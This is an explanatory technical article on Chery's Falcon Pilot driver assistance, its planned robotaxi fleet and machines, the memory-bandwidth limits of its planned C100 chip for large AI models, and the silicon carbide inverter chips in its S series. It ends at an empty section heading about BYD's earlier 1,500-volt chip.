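### AWE and Falcon Pilot

Chery sells its driver assistance under the name Falcon Pilot, not AWE. Both current versions include navigation assistance in cities and on motorways. The car follows the planned route, changes lanes and handles junctions under the driver's supervision.

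| Tier | Main functions | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 500 | City and motorway navigation assistance, parking | In a Jetour electric SUV, on presale from 99,900 yuan |
| Falcon 700 | The same functions, with one lidar and up to 560 TOPS | In the Tiggo 9, on sale from 172,900 yuan |
| Falcon 900 | Level 3 driving, with three lidars and up to 2,000 TOPS | Mass production planned for 2026 |

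Lidar measures distances with laser pulses, which helps in the dark and with objects that a camera system does not recognise. IT之家's *奇瑞捷途环游者 EV 预售发布* gives the Jetour's price, and 新浪汽车's *奇瑞瑞虎9猎鹰700版上市 限时焕新价17.29万元* (2026) gives the Tiggo's, which is a limited-time offer. SMM's *Chery's EXEED brand ushers in 3.0 era with technology-led brand overhaul* gives the equipment and production plan for Falcon 900.

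When Chery announced the Falcon tiers in March 2025, the lower-tier Falcon 500 could navigate in cities only along routes it had memorised, according to KrASIA's *Chery unveils Falcon smart driving system*. In January 2026, Chery said it would add general city navigation to Falcon 500 and fit Falcon to more than 35 models during the year, according to CGTN Japanese's *奇瑞汽車 AI戦略を本格展開 35車種超に先進知能技術を搭載へ* (2026).

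Falcon 500 in the Fulwin A9L saloon runs on a model from the Chinese supplier Momenta, so the Falcon name does not indicate who developed the software. Hu said that Chery's own technology competes with its suppliers' for a place in each car, and that a team whose work is worse has no right to ask others to use it. AWE therefore has to compete with suppliers' models. The November launch reports for the Jetour and the Tiggo do not mention AWE, and Hu did not name the first car that will have it.

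In June 2026 Chery agreed with Yinwang, Huawei's company for driving systems, to develop Level 3 and Level 4 automated driving and bring it into production by 2030, according to 21世纪经济报道's *奇瑞联手华为引望！L3、L4自动驾驶加速量产* (2026). The agreement gives Chery a fallback if AWE falls behind, but it also means that a future Level 3 Chery may not run on Chery's own models.

Automated parking already lets some cars move without a driver. According to Chery's *Beyond Laboratory Testing* (2026), the system can bring a car from up to two kilometres away on closed roads and has entered production in two export models, the Omoda E5 and the Jaecoo J7 SHS-P. Low speeds and closed roads make this much easier than driving in city traffic, since the car can stop when the system's confidence is low.

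### The factory-built robotaxi

Most robotaxis on the road today are converted passenger cars. Chery designed the cabin, chassis and steering of its robotaxi for driverless service from the start, and installs the sensors and computers at the factory. A passenger books through an app, sets the cabin temperature in advance and unlocks the door with their phone. Between trips, the car is supposed to reposition itself, recharge and go through cleaning and inspection.

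紫牛新闻 reports in *2026 奇瑞全球创新大会芜湖启幕，原生 Robotaxi、迅龙秒充、人形机器人集中亮相* (2026) that the robotaxi runs on AWE, while Chery said in its 20 October release that the vehicle has Falcon Pilot. Both can be true if AWE is the set of models and Falcon is the product that contains them. 紫牛新闻 also reports that the robotaxi and Chery's ordinary Falcon cars will exchange driving data. That would help the robotaxi most, because Chery sells far more ordinary cars than it will have robotaxis for years to come.

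A Level 4 car has no driver to step in when a part fails, so it needs backups. In a release before the conference, Chery (2026) listed "six-fold redundant execution safety" without naming the six systems. An earlier robotaxi that WeRide and Chery developed together had backups for steering, braking, parking, communication and power supply, according to Automotive World's *WeRide wins permit for autonomous robotaxi service in Shanghai* (2025). If two independent braking systems each failed on one trip in 100,000, both would fail on only one trip in 10 billion. But a fault in a shared cable or shared software could disable both at once, so the power supply needs a backup too. 闫 reports that Chery's new 48-volt electrical system is meant to provide backup power for cars at Level 3 and above.

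The rest of Chery's safety framework covers cabin-wide passenger protection, sensing (by touch, sight, sound and waves), driving-software training, remote monitoring and fleet management. Chery has not published test results for any of these. The car is in small-scale tests in Wuhu, but 凤凰网汽车 does not say whether a safety driver is on board. A manager at the robotaxi company Pony.ai told 交汇点新闻 (2026) that having a safety driver or not is the difference between zero and one.

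### What a fleet of 100,000 would require

Chery wants 100,000 robotaxis in operation worldwide by 2030. It could build them easily, since the group sells that many vehicles in less than two weeks, but putting them into service is much harder. WeRide has about 3,600 Level 4 vehicles in more than 60 cities. If Chery had 1,000 robotaxis in service at the end of 2027, its fleet would have to grow more than fourfold in each of the next three years to reach the target.

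Caocao, the ride-hailing arm of Chery's competitor Geely, also plans 100,000 robotaxis by 2030, according to Reuters' *Geely's Caocao to deploy thousands of fully customised robotaxis in 2027* (2026). It plans to deploy thousands in 2027, with large-scale deployment in 2028. Chery has announced no yearly figures for its own service. Li, Zhang and colleagues report in *China's Chery expects overseas-manufactured vehicles to top 50% of exports, exec says* that the service is to start in the United Arab Emirates in 2027. Chery also planned a cooperation agreement with K2, a company based there.

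Safety requirements become stricter as the fleet grows. If each robotaxi drives 200 kilometres a day, 100,000 of them cover 20 million kilometres. A fault that causes a crash once in 10 million kilometres might never appear in a pilot project, but it would cause two crashes a day in the full fleet. Pony.ai's cars have driven more than 100 million kilometres on public roads, and Chery's fleet would drive 100 million every five days.

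Legal conditions differ from place to place. The permit that WeRide, Chery and a taxi company received in July 2025 covered one district of Shanghai, which WeRide counted as its tenth city. Chery says that its driver assistance meets the requirements for market entry in more than 130 countries, but permission to sell a car with driver assistance does not include permission to run it without a driver. According to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, Jin Yuzhi, the head of Yinwang, said that responsibility shifts from the driver to the system from Level 3 upwards, and that mandatory Chinese safety standards connected with Level 3 take effect on 1 July 2027. Chery would therefore need insurance and clear contracts with fleet operators as well as permits.

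Fares also have to cover the costs. A robotaxi that costs 200,000 yuan and lasts five years loses about 110 yuan in value a day, or 5.5 yuan per ride at 20 rides a day. These numbers are illustrative, because Chery has not published a price or a service life. Energy, repairs, cleaning, depots and staff who help stranded cars add to this cost. Many of these costs continue while a car is idle, so a fleet can reach its target size and still lose money.

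### What the different machines can share

Chery also builds robots, electric aircraft and farm machines, and says that they draw on the same AI. In its 4 November release, it lists the shared abilities as perception, understanding of meaning and decision-making. Chief technology officer Gao Xinhua gave reporters a broader explanation, mentioning lightweight construction, batteries and motors for the aircraft as well as automated driving and sensors. By his account, much of what the machines share is engineering departments and parts, which is plausible and does not require a common AI model.

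Some of the AI can carry over too. A network that recognises people, vehicles and obstacles has learned image features that are useful to a tractor or a robot, although developers have to retrain it for new camera positions and objects. Methods for planning a path around an obstacle also transfer. The control software has to be different because it depends on how the machine moves. A stationary car is stable, but an aircraft has to keep producing lift to stay in the air, and a humanoid robot has to balance even when it stands still.

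Chery's five-seat aircraft, the Lingxiao J506, has a target speed of 350 kilometres per hour, or 97 metres a second. Sensors with a range of 200 metres would give it two seconds' warning of an obstacle, compared with 12 seconds for a car in town. Its target range is more than 1,000 kilometres, a flight of almost three hours at that speed. The J506 is a much more ambitious design than the smaller Q212, which carries two people at 120 kilometres per hour for a little over an hour. Chery's *Redefining Mobility* (2026) says that CheryMind and AWE support the J506's autonomous flight, but gives no details of a flight test.

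Regulatory approval may limit the sharing more than the technology does. Aviation authorities assess an aircraft's design and software before it may carry paying passengers, and they do not accept a car's certificate as a substitute. If a car and an aircraft ran the same model, an update that improved the car could force Chery to prove the aircraft's safety again. It would be more practical to share data and early training, then give each machine its own model and update it only after new tests.

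The farm machines have the strongest real-world results. They sow and spray by themselves, using positioning accurate to centimetres. On large fields in north-eastern China, one worker can supervise several machines, which raised the area each worker covers in a day from 10 to 53 hectares. Level 4 is easier to reach in a field than in a city because there is no oncoming traffic and a tractor can wait for help. On a potato farm, energy costs fell by 74 per cent and maintenance costs by 59 per cent, though most of that saving probably comes from electric motors rather than AI.

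Chery's English release gives a total of 66,700 hectares of automated field operations. The Chinese outlet 紫牛新闻 gives the same amount as one million 亩次, a unit that counts a field again each time a machine works it. Sowing a hectare and later spraying it twice therefore counts as three hectares.

### Counting the robots

Chery's robots come from its subsidiary AiMOGA, which says it reuses 70 per cent of Chery's core vehicle technologies. AiMOGA does not explain how it counts technologies, so the percentage is weak evidence of how similar the robots are to the cars. Mail & Guardian's *Chery's AI leap* (2026) describes the range: Mornine and Molly are humanoids that greet customers and guide visitors, Mogard directs traffic, Mocare provides information in hospitals and Argos is a robot dog. Mogard moves on a wheeled base, so it does not have to balance on two legs.

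The Chinese reports say that AiMOGA has exported more than 2,000 robots, while Chery's English releases say that it has delivered more than 3,000 commercially. The larger number presumably includes robots sold in China, which would explain the difference. Neither figure shows how many robots are in regular use.

The 2,000 exported robots are spread over 60 countries, an average of about 33 per country. Some may well be in Chery's own showrooms, since greeting customers is one of Mornine's main jobs. Chery opened pre-orders for its home robot, Mobo, on 21 October. Mobo is supposed to patrol the home, remind older people about their health and help children with their studies. This will be harder than greeting customers because Mobo will work in rooms its developers have never seen, without trained staff nearby.

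## The C100 computing chip

Chery has published enough figures for the C100, planned for 2027, to estimate how fast the chip could run a world model with 100 billion parameters. For much of the work, the speed depends on how quickly the chip can read its memory and hardly at all on its computing throughput of 2,400 TOPS.

### From many control units to one computer

Chery calls the C100 a central computing chip. In an older car, separate electronic control units run the engine, the brakes, the windows and the radio. A car can have dozens of these units, each with its own processor, housing and software, often from different suppliers. Carmakers first merged units with related functions, so one computer handled driver assistance and another handled the cabin. Gasgoo's *The Automotive Chip Arms Race, Should Return to the Essence of Experience* (2026) describes central computing as the next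 stage, in which a few core chips take over the functions of many units. Simple controllers remain near the doors, lights and motors to pass on signals and carry out commands.

Suppose a passenger in a parked car is about to open the door as a cyclist approaches from behind. The rear camera belongs to the driving system, the warning light to the cabin, and the latch to the body electronics. If these systems have separate units, three suppliers must agree in advance on the messages the units exchange, and a carmaker that thinks of this function only after the car goes on sale may be unable to add it. With a central computer, the carmaker can write one program that checks the camera and holds the latch shut, and send it to cars already on the road.

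The functions can also share computing power. The driving software needs little of it while the car is parked, so the cabin assistant could use the rest. But a frozen navigation screen must not delay the brakes, so engineers reserve processor time and memory that only safety functions can use. A single hardware fault could also disable functions that used to fail separately, which makes a backup more important.

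Chery has not said which functions the C100 will take over. The M series is for vehicle control, so the C100 probably won't replace every controller. 闫 reports that Chery's new 48-volt electrical system cuts the number of smart controllers to 16 and saves 6 kilograms of copper per car. 闫 does not give the earlier number or connect the system to the C100. Chery could also build central computers without its own chip, because it has agreed to adopt Qualcomm's Snapdragon Ride Flex, which serves the same purpose, according to Internet Info Agency (2026).

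### What the parts of the chip do

Monika reports that the C100 is a heterogeneous multicore chip, which means it combines several kinds of processing core. Its central processing unit (CPU) is suited to long sequences of varied instructions with many decisions. The NPU does a few simple operations in enormous numbers, mainly multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. These steps make up almost all of a neural network's computation. An NPU with 1,200 TOPS running at 1.5 billion clock cycles per second would need about 400,000 circuits that each do one multiplication and one addition per cycle.

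The chip first writes each camera image to memory. The NPU reads the image and the model's parameters, then writes back a result, such as the positions of other cars and a path to follow. The CPU checks the path against fixed rules, such as that the car must be able to stop before any solid object, and sends commands to the steering and brakes. Most chips of this type also have a graphics processor for the screens and a circuit that corrects the brightness and colours of camera images, but Chery has not listed either for the C100.

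Memory on the chip itself is fast but small. Separate memory chips beside the processor hold far more, but the data has to travel over a limited number of wires. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes that can cross that connection per second. Designers try to reduce this traffic. For example, Black Sesame, a Chinese maker of driving chips, gives its NPU its own fast memory and a second memory shared with other parts of the chip.

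This helps with camera images and intermediate results, but a model with 100 billion parameters is far too big to fit. Even the BR100, a large data-centre chip from the Chinese company Biren, has only 300 megabytes of on-chip cache, according to lecture slides by ZOMI. At one byte per parameter, the model Chery has in mind is more than 300 times larger than that cache. The NPU therefore has to fetch the parameters repeatedly from the separate memory chips.

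### Chery's figures

| Property | Published figure | Per chip, if both are equal |
|---|---|---|
| CPU speed | 1,000K DMIPS for two CPUs | 500K DMIPS |
| NPU speed | 2,400 TOPS for two NPUs | 1,200 TOPS |
| Memory bandwidth | 600 GB/s, for one chip or two | 300 or 600 GB/s |
| Target model | 100 billion parameters | Not stated |

These figures come from Chery's presentation. IT之家 reported them from the conference hall, and TechNode cites that report, so TechNode's article does not separately confirm them. In its English release, Chery describes the Ziwei chips as independently developed but gives no specifications.

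DMIPS measures how fast a CPU runs Dhrystone, a small test program from 1984. One DMIPS is roughly the speed of a VAX-11/780, a minicomputer of the late 1970s, so the two CPUs together would be about a million times as fast. Each CPU would have about 17 cores if each core reached 30,000 DMIPS, a plausible value for a modern car chip. Dhrystone fits into the fast memory on the chip, so the result is a poor guide to the CPU's speed on programs that need a lot of data from outside the chip.

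No report specifies whether the 600 GB/s is for one chip or for the pair. TechNode includes it in the two-NPU configuration, which suggests the pair, but IT之家 just lists it after the NPU figure. Another clue is the speed of current memory. Axera, a Chinese chip company, makes the AX8860 for running large models outside data centres. It reads 256 bits at a time from LPDDR5X, a common low-power memory, and reaches 273 GB/s, according to IT之家's *爱芯元智 AX8860 系列大算力芯片发布，性能对标英伟达 DGX Spark 但价格更低* (2026).

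Two C100s with connections of that width and slightly faster memory would reach 600 GB/s together. One chip could reach 600 GB/s alone with a connection twice as wide, but the chip and its circuit board would cost more. The calculations below assume 600 GB/s for the pair. If each chip has 600 GB/s, all the reading times halve.

### Why memory limits a large model

Many AI models work with tokens, small units that each stand for part of a word, a patch of an image or a step in a planned path. These models usually generate output one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. In a dense model, every parameter contributes to every token, so the NPU must read the whole model from memory for each token. It uses each parameter for only one multiplication and one addition per token.

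Suppose a model has N parameters of b bytes each, and the computer has a bandwidth of B bytes per second and a peak rate of P operations per second. Processing k tokens together then takes at least

t = max(N·b / B, 2·N·k / P)

The first term is the time taken to read the parameters, and the second is the time taken to do the arithmetic. The chip can do both at once, so the total time is the longer of the two.

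To generate one token, the NPUs would have to read all 100 billion parameters. At 8 bits (one byte) each, that is 100 GB, which takes 167 milliseconds at 600 GB/s. The arithmetic requires 0.2 trillion operations, which take 0.08 milliseconds at 2,400 TOPS. The NPUs would therefore spend more than 99.9 per cent of the time waiting for memory.

Developers can store each parameter in 4 bits, usually with some loss of accuracy. The model then takes up 50 GB and the reading time falls to 83 milliseconds, which raises the limit from 6 to 12 tokens per second. Doubling the bandwidth would double both rates, while doubling the TOPS would barely change them.

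At 60 kilometres per hour, a car travels 1.4 metres in 83 milliseconds. If the model needs ten tokens to describe a manoeuvre, the car travels 14 metres before the description is complete. In practice the distance would be somewhat longer, because programs rarely reach the full bandwidth and other software uses the same memory. The camera images are a small part of the memory traffic. Eight 8-megapixel cameras, at 30 images per second and 2 bytes per pixel, produce less than 4 GB/s.

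Li Auto, another Chinese carmaker, has run into this limit. Its previous computing platform could not run a new three-dimensional vision model natively because of memory bandwidth and inefficient data movement, according to IT之家's *理想汽车 CTO 谢炎台积电 OIP 论坛开讲，解读马赫 M100 从技术到应用全流程* (2026). Li Auto's own chip, the Mach M100, passes intermediate results directly between computing units instead of through memory. This technique would help less with a dense model of 100 billion parameters, because most of that model's memory traffic is the parameters themselves.

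### Two chips for one model

Reaching 83 milliseconds also requires both chips to read at the same time. Developers can do this by storing half of every layer of the model on each chip, but the chips then have to exchange results in every layer. With 80 layers and two 10-microsecond exchanges per layer, this adds 1.6 milliseconds per token, which is little for a dense model but matters for a faster one.

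Developers could instead put the first half of the layers on one chip and the second half on the other. The chips would exchange data far less often, but each token would have to pass through them in turn. If each chip has 300 GB/s of memory bandwidth, a token takes 167 milliseconds even with 4-bit weights. Axera puts the scaling efficiency of linked AX8860 chips at about 80 per cent, so linking them loses part of the added speed. Chery has not described the link between two C100s.

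Using both chips for one model also conflicts with using one as a backup. If one chip fails, the other may lack the memory for the whole model and would have only half the bandwidth. The car would then need a smaller model that can at least bring it to a safe stop. If Chery keeps the second chip in reserve, a robotaxi has only 1,200 TOPS and perhaps 300 GB/s for normal driving.

### Mixture-of-experts models

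A mixture-of-experts model avoids reading many of its parameters for each token. It divides most of them into groups called experts. In each layer, a small network called a router scores the experts for each token and passes the token to the few with the highest scores. A model with 100 billion parameters might use only 10 billion of them for each token. At 4 bits each, these take up 5 GB, so reading them takes about 8 milliseconds and the limit rises to 120 tokens per second. The memory still has to hold all 50 GB, because the next token may need different experts.

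Smaller models of this type already run on car chips. Gasgoo reports that Qualcomm's 8797 can smoothly run one with 30 billion parameters. Nakul Duggal, who heads Qualcomm's automotive business, said the company had deployed a 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen in 2026, which he called an industry first for an on-device model. The model planned for the C100 has more than three times as many parameters. If the same share were active, it would need more than three times the bandwidth to generate tokens at the same rate.

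The gain is smaller for camera images. All the tokens of an image are available from the start, so the model can process them together and read each parameter once for many tokens. Different tokens use different experts, so if eight cameras supply 250 tokens each, the 2,000 tokens will probably use nearly all the experts. The NPUs then have to read almost the whole model, as they would for a dense one.

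The table compares these cases for a model with 100 billion parameters, assuming a peak rate of 2,400 TOPS in both number formats.

| Task | Reading | Arithmetic | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 8 bits, one output token | 167 ms | 0.08 ms | 167 ms |
| Dense, 4 bits, one output token | 83 ms | 0.08 ms | 83 ms |
| Mixture of experts, 4 bits, one output token | 8 ms | 0.008 ms | 8 ms |
| Dense, 4 bits, 2,000 image tokens | 83 ms | 167 ms | 167 ms |
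| Mixture of experts, 4 bits, 2,000 image tokens | 83 ms | 17 ms | 83 ms |

The chip's peak rate sets the limit only when a dense model processes images. Processing new images and generating ten tokens would take about 160 milliseconds with a mixture-of-experts model and about 920 milliseconds with a dense one. Both totals include nine further passes, because the pass that processes the images also produces the first token. At 60 kilometres per hour, the car travels less than 3 metres in 160 milliseconds and about 15 metres in 920 milliseconds.

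Longer histories slow the model down further. To avoid reprocessing old tokens, the computer stores intermediate results for each one and reads them back for every new token. In a typical large model, these results take up about 0.3 megabytes per token. Five sets of images from the eight cameras make 10,000 tokens, or 3 gigabytes of stored results, and reading them back adds 5 milliseconds to each output token. The delay matters much more when a token would otherwise take 8 milliseconds than when it would take 83.

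### Using the idle arithmetic

Developers can also batch several tasks together, so that the NPUs read the parameters once for all of them. Data centres do this with requests from different users. A car has fewer tasks at once, but a world model could predict the results of 20 possible manoeuvres in parallel. With a dense 4-bit model, about 1,000 tokens can share each reading before the arithmetic takes longer than the reading.

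Batching doesn't make any single result arrive sooner. To look three seconds ahead in steps of half a second, the model has to make six predictions in a row, because each starts from the previous one. At 83 milliseconds per step, this takes about half a second, whether the car compares one manoeuvre or 20. It takes longer if each predicted scene consists of many tokens.

Speculative decoding shortens the wait. A small draft model quickly proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass. The large model keeps the proposals before the first one it rejects, then adds a token of its own. With a suitable rule for accepting proposals, the output has the same statistical distribution as the large model's output alone.

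For example, the draft model might propose four tokens, each with an 80 per cent chance of acceptance if the large model has accepted the ones before it. One pass of the large model would then produce an average of 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ ≈ 3.4 tokens. A dense model at 4 bits would produce 39 tokens per second instead of 12, including the time taken to run a draft model with 1 billion parameters. The gain depends on how predictable the output is, so it would be largest on an empty motorway and smallest in an unusual situation, when a quick answer matters most.

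Speculative decoding doesn't work well with mixture-of-experts models. To check four proposed tokens, the large model has to process five tokens, which may all need different experts. If each token uses a tenth of the experts and the choices are independent, the five together need about 41 per cent of them. Reading those experts takes 34 milliseconds and yields an average of 3.4 tokens, which is slightly slower than generating the tokens one by one. Neighbouring tokens often share some experts, so speculative decoding may still give a small gain.

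### A small model for driving, a large one for reasoning

A more practical solution may be to let a small model drive while the large one works on questions that can wait. A driving model with 2 billion parameters at 8 bits takes up 2 GB, which the NPUs can read in just over 3 milliseconds. If it needs one pass per decision and makes ten decisions a second, it uses 20 GB/s, about 3 per cent of the bandwidth, and the large model can use most of the rest.

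A dense model with 100 billion 4-bit parameters could generate about 200 tokens in the 18 seconds between the roadworks sign and the cones in the earlier example, enough for several sentences of reasoning about the sign and the route. If a lorry hid the sign until the last 80 metres, the model would have time for fewer than 60 tokens, and the small model would have to slow the car without waiting for the large model's answer.

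The two models share the same memory, so the chip has to give the small one priority. Otherwise, a long read by the large model could delay an urgent decision. A delay of 50 milliseconds at 120 kilometres per hour adds 1.7 metres to the stopping distance. For a safety function, engineers therefore have to show that the longest possible delay, not just the average, is short enough.

A carmaker can also use separate hardware for the large model. In August 2026, the Chinese chipmaker SiEngine began mass deliveries of the TianGong 100, an accelerator that carmakers can add to a car's existing computer, according to Gasgoo's *SiEngine begins mass deliveries of TianGong 100 AI accelerator chip*. If the accelerator has its own memory, the large model cannot slow down the driving software. But the accelerator also needs power and cooling, which reduces the savings from central computing.

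Chery has not said which of these methods it will use or how fast the model is meant to run. The published bandwidth would be enough for a mixture-of-experts model or a large model that runs slowly in the background, but not for a dense model of that size directly controlling the car, unless it needed very few output tokens.

### Why TOPS figures are hard to compare

The same chip can have several TOPS figures. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip, reaches 624 trillion operations per second with 8-bit whole numbers, 312 trillion with a common 16-bit format and 156 trillion with a more precise format, according to ZOMI's slides. Some NPUs can skip multiplications by zero if the zeros follow a fixed pattern, a feature called sparsity. Makers often count the skipped operations, which can double the figure.

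Chery has not given the number format for its 2,400 TOPS or said whether the figure includes sparsity. If it refers to 4-bit numbers with sparsity, the pair might reach only 600 TOPS with 8-bit arithmetic and without sparsity. At that rate, the dense model's minimum time for the camera images in the table would rise from 167 to about 670 milliseconds. The times for single output tokens would stay the same, because they depend on memory.

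Axera specifies that the AX8860's 256 TOPS is for 4-bit numbers without sparsity. Nvidia advertises up to 1,000 TOPS at 4 bits with sparsity for the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI. But when Axera ran a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters on both, the AX8860 generated tokens 30 per cent faster and processed input 25 per cent faster. Both have a memory bandwidth of 273 GB/s. Axera chose the test and may have chosen one that suits its chip, but the result shows that advertised TOPS can be a poor guide to actual speed.

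Chips also differ in how much of their peak rate they can use. Li Auto says the Mach M100 has an actual operating efficiency above 82 per cent, according to Internet Info Agency's *Li Auto Unveils World's First Dynamic Dataflow AI Chip, Mach M100* (2026). That figure is hard to interpret without knowing the task, because a chip may keep most of its circuits busy when it processes camera images and almost none when it generates text.

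Carmakers still advertise TOPS because a single number is easy to compare. Gasgoo observes that less than 1,000 TOPS on one chip now seems low for a high-end car; the C100 would have 1,200. Gasgoo also reports that many drivers notice little improvement beyond a faster start-up, and still experience stuttering screens and slow voice responses. Limited memory bandwidth could explain some of these problems, but poor software and slow connections to online services can also cause them.

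### Missing specifications

Chery has not said who manufactures the C100 or which process node, or generation of manufacturing technology, it uses. Newer nodes fit more transistors into the same area and use less energy per operation, but they cost more and fewer factories offer them. The choice of manufacturer therefore affects the chip's speed, price and supply.

Whether the 2027 date is realistic also depends on the manufacturing schedule. Before production, a company sends the finished design to the factory, which is called tape-out, and then tests the first samples. The Mach M100 was taped out in May 2025 and went into cars in the second quarter of 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *理想汽車發表5奈米晶片 由台積電代工*. At that pace, Chery would have to tape out the C100 by about the end of 2026 to have it in cars at the end of 2027. None of the conference reports mentions a tape-out. If Chery has not taped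 out the chip yet, it is more likely to have samples in 2027 than to have the chip in cars.

Power draw affects cooling and range. An AX8860 module is rated at 40 watts for 256 TOPS. At the same efficiency, 2,400 TOPS would take 375 watts. In city traffic at an average of 30 kilometres per hour, that would add 1.25 kilowatt-hours per 100 kilometres, or about 8 per cent for an electric car that otherwise uses 15. On a motorway, the computer would use a quarter as much energy over the same distance because the trip takes a quarter of the time. The C100 could be more efficient if it uses a newer process node, and its NPUs would draw less power while waiting for data from memory. In a humanoid robot with a 1-kilowatt-hour battery, a 375-watt computer would drain the battery in less than three hours, even without counting the energy used for movement.

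The model's parameters take up 100 GB at 8 bits, and the operating system, camera data and other models also need memory. A pair of chips with 128 GB could hold all of this, while a pair with 64 GB would have to store the parameters at 4 bits. Xiaomi's Xring D100 supports up to 160 GB and models with up to 200 billion parameters, according to *Xiaomi создала первый в Китае 3-нм чип для автопилота* (2026). A 200-billion-parameter model would not fit in 160 GB at 8 bits, so Xiaomi must be counting on a more compact format.

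That much memory is expensive. The DGX Spark costs 4,999 dollars with 64 GB and 6,950 dollars with 128 GB, a difference of about 13,000 yuan. Chery would pay less than a retail customer, but even half the difference would be over 6 per cent of the price of the 99,900-yuan Jetour electric SUV. The expense could be easier to justify in a robotaxi, which can earn fares all day. Chery has not named the first vehicle for the C100, so it is unclear whether the chip is mainly for robotaxis and expensive cars or for the ordinary models that make up most of its sales.

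## The S-series power chips and M-series control chips

The Ziwei S series is for the inverter, which turns the battery's direct current into alternating current for the motor. Chery has published enough figures to compare the S1500 with other makers' chips. It has published little about the M series beyond its purpose, which is vehicle control.

### How an inverter drives a motor

A battery supplies a steady voltage, but the motor needs three alternating currents that peak one after another, so that their combined magnetic field rotates and turns the rotor. The inverter produces these currents with three pairs of electronic switches, one pair for each motor terminal. In each pair, the upper switch connects the terminal to the battery's positive side, and the lower switch connects it to the negative side.

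A switch is either on or off, so the inverter cannot produce an intermediate voltage directly. Instead, it switches each motor terminal between the battery's positive and negative sides, perhaps 10,000 times a second, and varies the share of time spent on each. With an 800-volt battery, a terminal that spends three-quarters of each cycle on the positive side averages 600 volts. The motor's windings resist quick changes in current, so the current follows the average voltage instead of the pulses. The inverter smoothly raises and lowers the share of time on the positive side to turn the current into a wave.

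A microcontroller measures the currents and the rotor's position, then calculates when each switch should next turn on or off. Texas Instruments' reference design for an 800-volt, 300-kilowatt inverter (*汽车类大功率、高性能 SiC 牵引逆变器参考设计*) completes this loop in less than 2 microseconds, which helps the motor turn smoothly.

The switches lose energy in two ways. A switch that is on has a small resistance, so it heats up with the square of the current (conduction loss). Each change between on and off also takes some tens of nanoseconds, during which the chip carries a large current while a high voltage still lies across it (switching loss). While a switch carries the current I, it loses roughly

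P = I²R + f(E_on + E_off)

Here R is its resistance, f is the number of on-off cycles per second, and E_on and E_off are the energies lost in switching on and off. If 800 volts and 400 amperes overlap for 50 nanoseconds, each switching event loses about 8 millijoules. With two events per cycle and 10,000 cycles per second, the switching loss is about 160 watts.

In a simulation of a 125-kilowatt converter for battery storage, BASiC Semiconductor (2024) raised the switching frequency from 32,000 to 40,000 cycles per second. Switching loss rose from 100 to 125 watts per switch, while conduction loss stayed at about 100 watts. Faster switching gives a smoother current but produces more heat.

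### Why silicon carbide suits high voltages

When a switch is off, a layer inside the chip has to hold back the voltage. If the electric field in this layer exceeds the material's breakdown field, the chip starts to conduct and may be destroyed. The Japanese chipmaker ROHM gives the breakdown field as 0.3 megavolts per centimetre for silicon and 2.8 for silicon carbide. A silicon carbide layer can therefore be about a tenth as thick for the same voltage, and it can contain more of the electrons that carry the current. For an ideal layer, the resistance multiplied by the area is

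R·A = 4V² / (ε·μ·E³)

V is the voltage the layer must block, E is the breakdown field, μ is the electron mobility and ε is the permittivity, a measure of how the material responds to an electric field. Resistance is inversely proportional to the cube of the breakdown field, so a ninefold increase in the field reduces it greatly. With typical material values, a 1,500-volt layer has a resistance of about 240 milliohm square centimetres (mΩ·cm²) in silicon and about 0.5 in silicon carbide. Real chips have more resistance because the current also passes through contacts, a control channel and the supporting material.

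Carmakers that use silicon avoid this resistance with a switch called an insulated-gate bipolar transistor (IGBT). While it is on, an IGBT fills the layer with extra charge, which it has to clear before it can block current again, so switching off wastes more energy. According to ROHM, an all-silicon-carbide module has 74 per cent less switching loss than a module with silicon IGBTs and diodes. An IGBT also loses around a volt even at small currents, which makes it less efficient in gentle driving. The silicon carbide switch, a transistor called a MOSFET, loses less voltage as the current falls.

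The trade newspaper 中国电子报 (2024) puts the gain in range at 6 per cent for the same battery. The benefit is greatest in high-voltage cars, and sales in China reflect this. According to Guosen Securities figures in 钛媒体's *英飞凌续约Wolfspeed*, silicon carbide had 30.9 per cent of the market for main-drive modules in new electric and hybrid cars in the first five months of 2026. About a third of the cars had 800-volt systems, and 77 per cent of those used silicon carbide. If all the cars had similar numbers of modules, only about 8 per cent of the other cars used it.

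### The S1500's voltage rating

Chery gives seven figures for the S1500, which describe different things, from a single chip to a whole drive system.

| Property | Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage class | 1,500 V | The chip when it is off |
| Output current | 1,450 A | A module with several chips |
| Specific on-resistance | 2.0 mΩ·cm² | The chip when it is on, as resistance times area |
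| Maximum temperature | 200 °C | The inside of the chip |
| Short-circuit withstand time | 2 microseconds | The chip during a fault |
| Peak efficiency | At least 99.6% | Presumably the inverter |
| Safety class | ASIL-D | Presumably the drive system |

The voltage class is the chip's blocking voltage, which a glossary on HKEXnews defines as the maximum voltage a device can withstand in its off-state. The car's electrical system has to run at a much lower voltage. When a switch cuts off a current, the wiring's inductance opposes the change and adds a spike to the battery voltage. If 1,000 amperes stop within 50 nanoseconds in a circuit with 10 nanohenries of inductance, the spike is 200 volts. The battery's voltage also rises as it charges, and chips fail more often if they operate close to their limit.

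Engineers therefore usually choose chips rated at 650 or 750 volts for a 400-volt car and 1,200 volts for an 800-volt car. GII Research reports that BYD, Chery's larger Chinese competitor, is raising the rating to 1,500 to 1,700 volts as it moves to 1,000-volt cars.

Reports on Chery blur the distinction between a car's voltage and a chip's voltage rating. 闫 writes that the S series, from the S750 to the S1500, covers "platforms" from 750 to 1,500 volts. These figures are almost certainly chip ratings, because the S1500 would have no margin for voltage spikes in a 1,500-volt car. As ratings, they would make the S750 suitable for 400-volt cars and the S1500 for cars of about 1,000 volts. Chery has not named a car for either chip.

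The ideal layer's resistance grows with the square of its voltage rating, so a 1,500-volt layer has 1.56 times the resistance of a 1,200-volt layer of the same area. In an 800-volt car, Chery would have to use larger chips to compensate and would gain little from the extra voltage margin.

Chery's fast-charging system, which 闫 puts at 1.44 megawatts, helps explain the rating. Delivering that power at 1,000 volts takes 1,440 amperes, compared with 1,800 at 800 volts, and would produce 36 per cent less heat in a given cable. The charging current need not pass through the inverter, but the inverter is usually connected to the same high-voltage circuit and has to withstand its voltage.

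### BYD's earlier 1,500-volt chip

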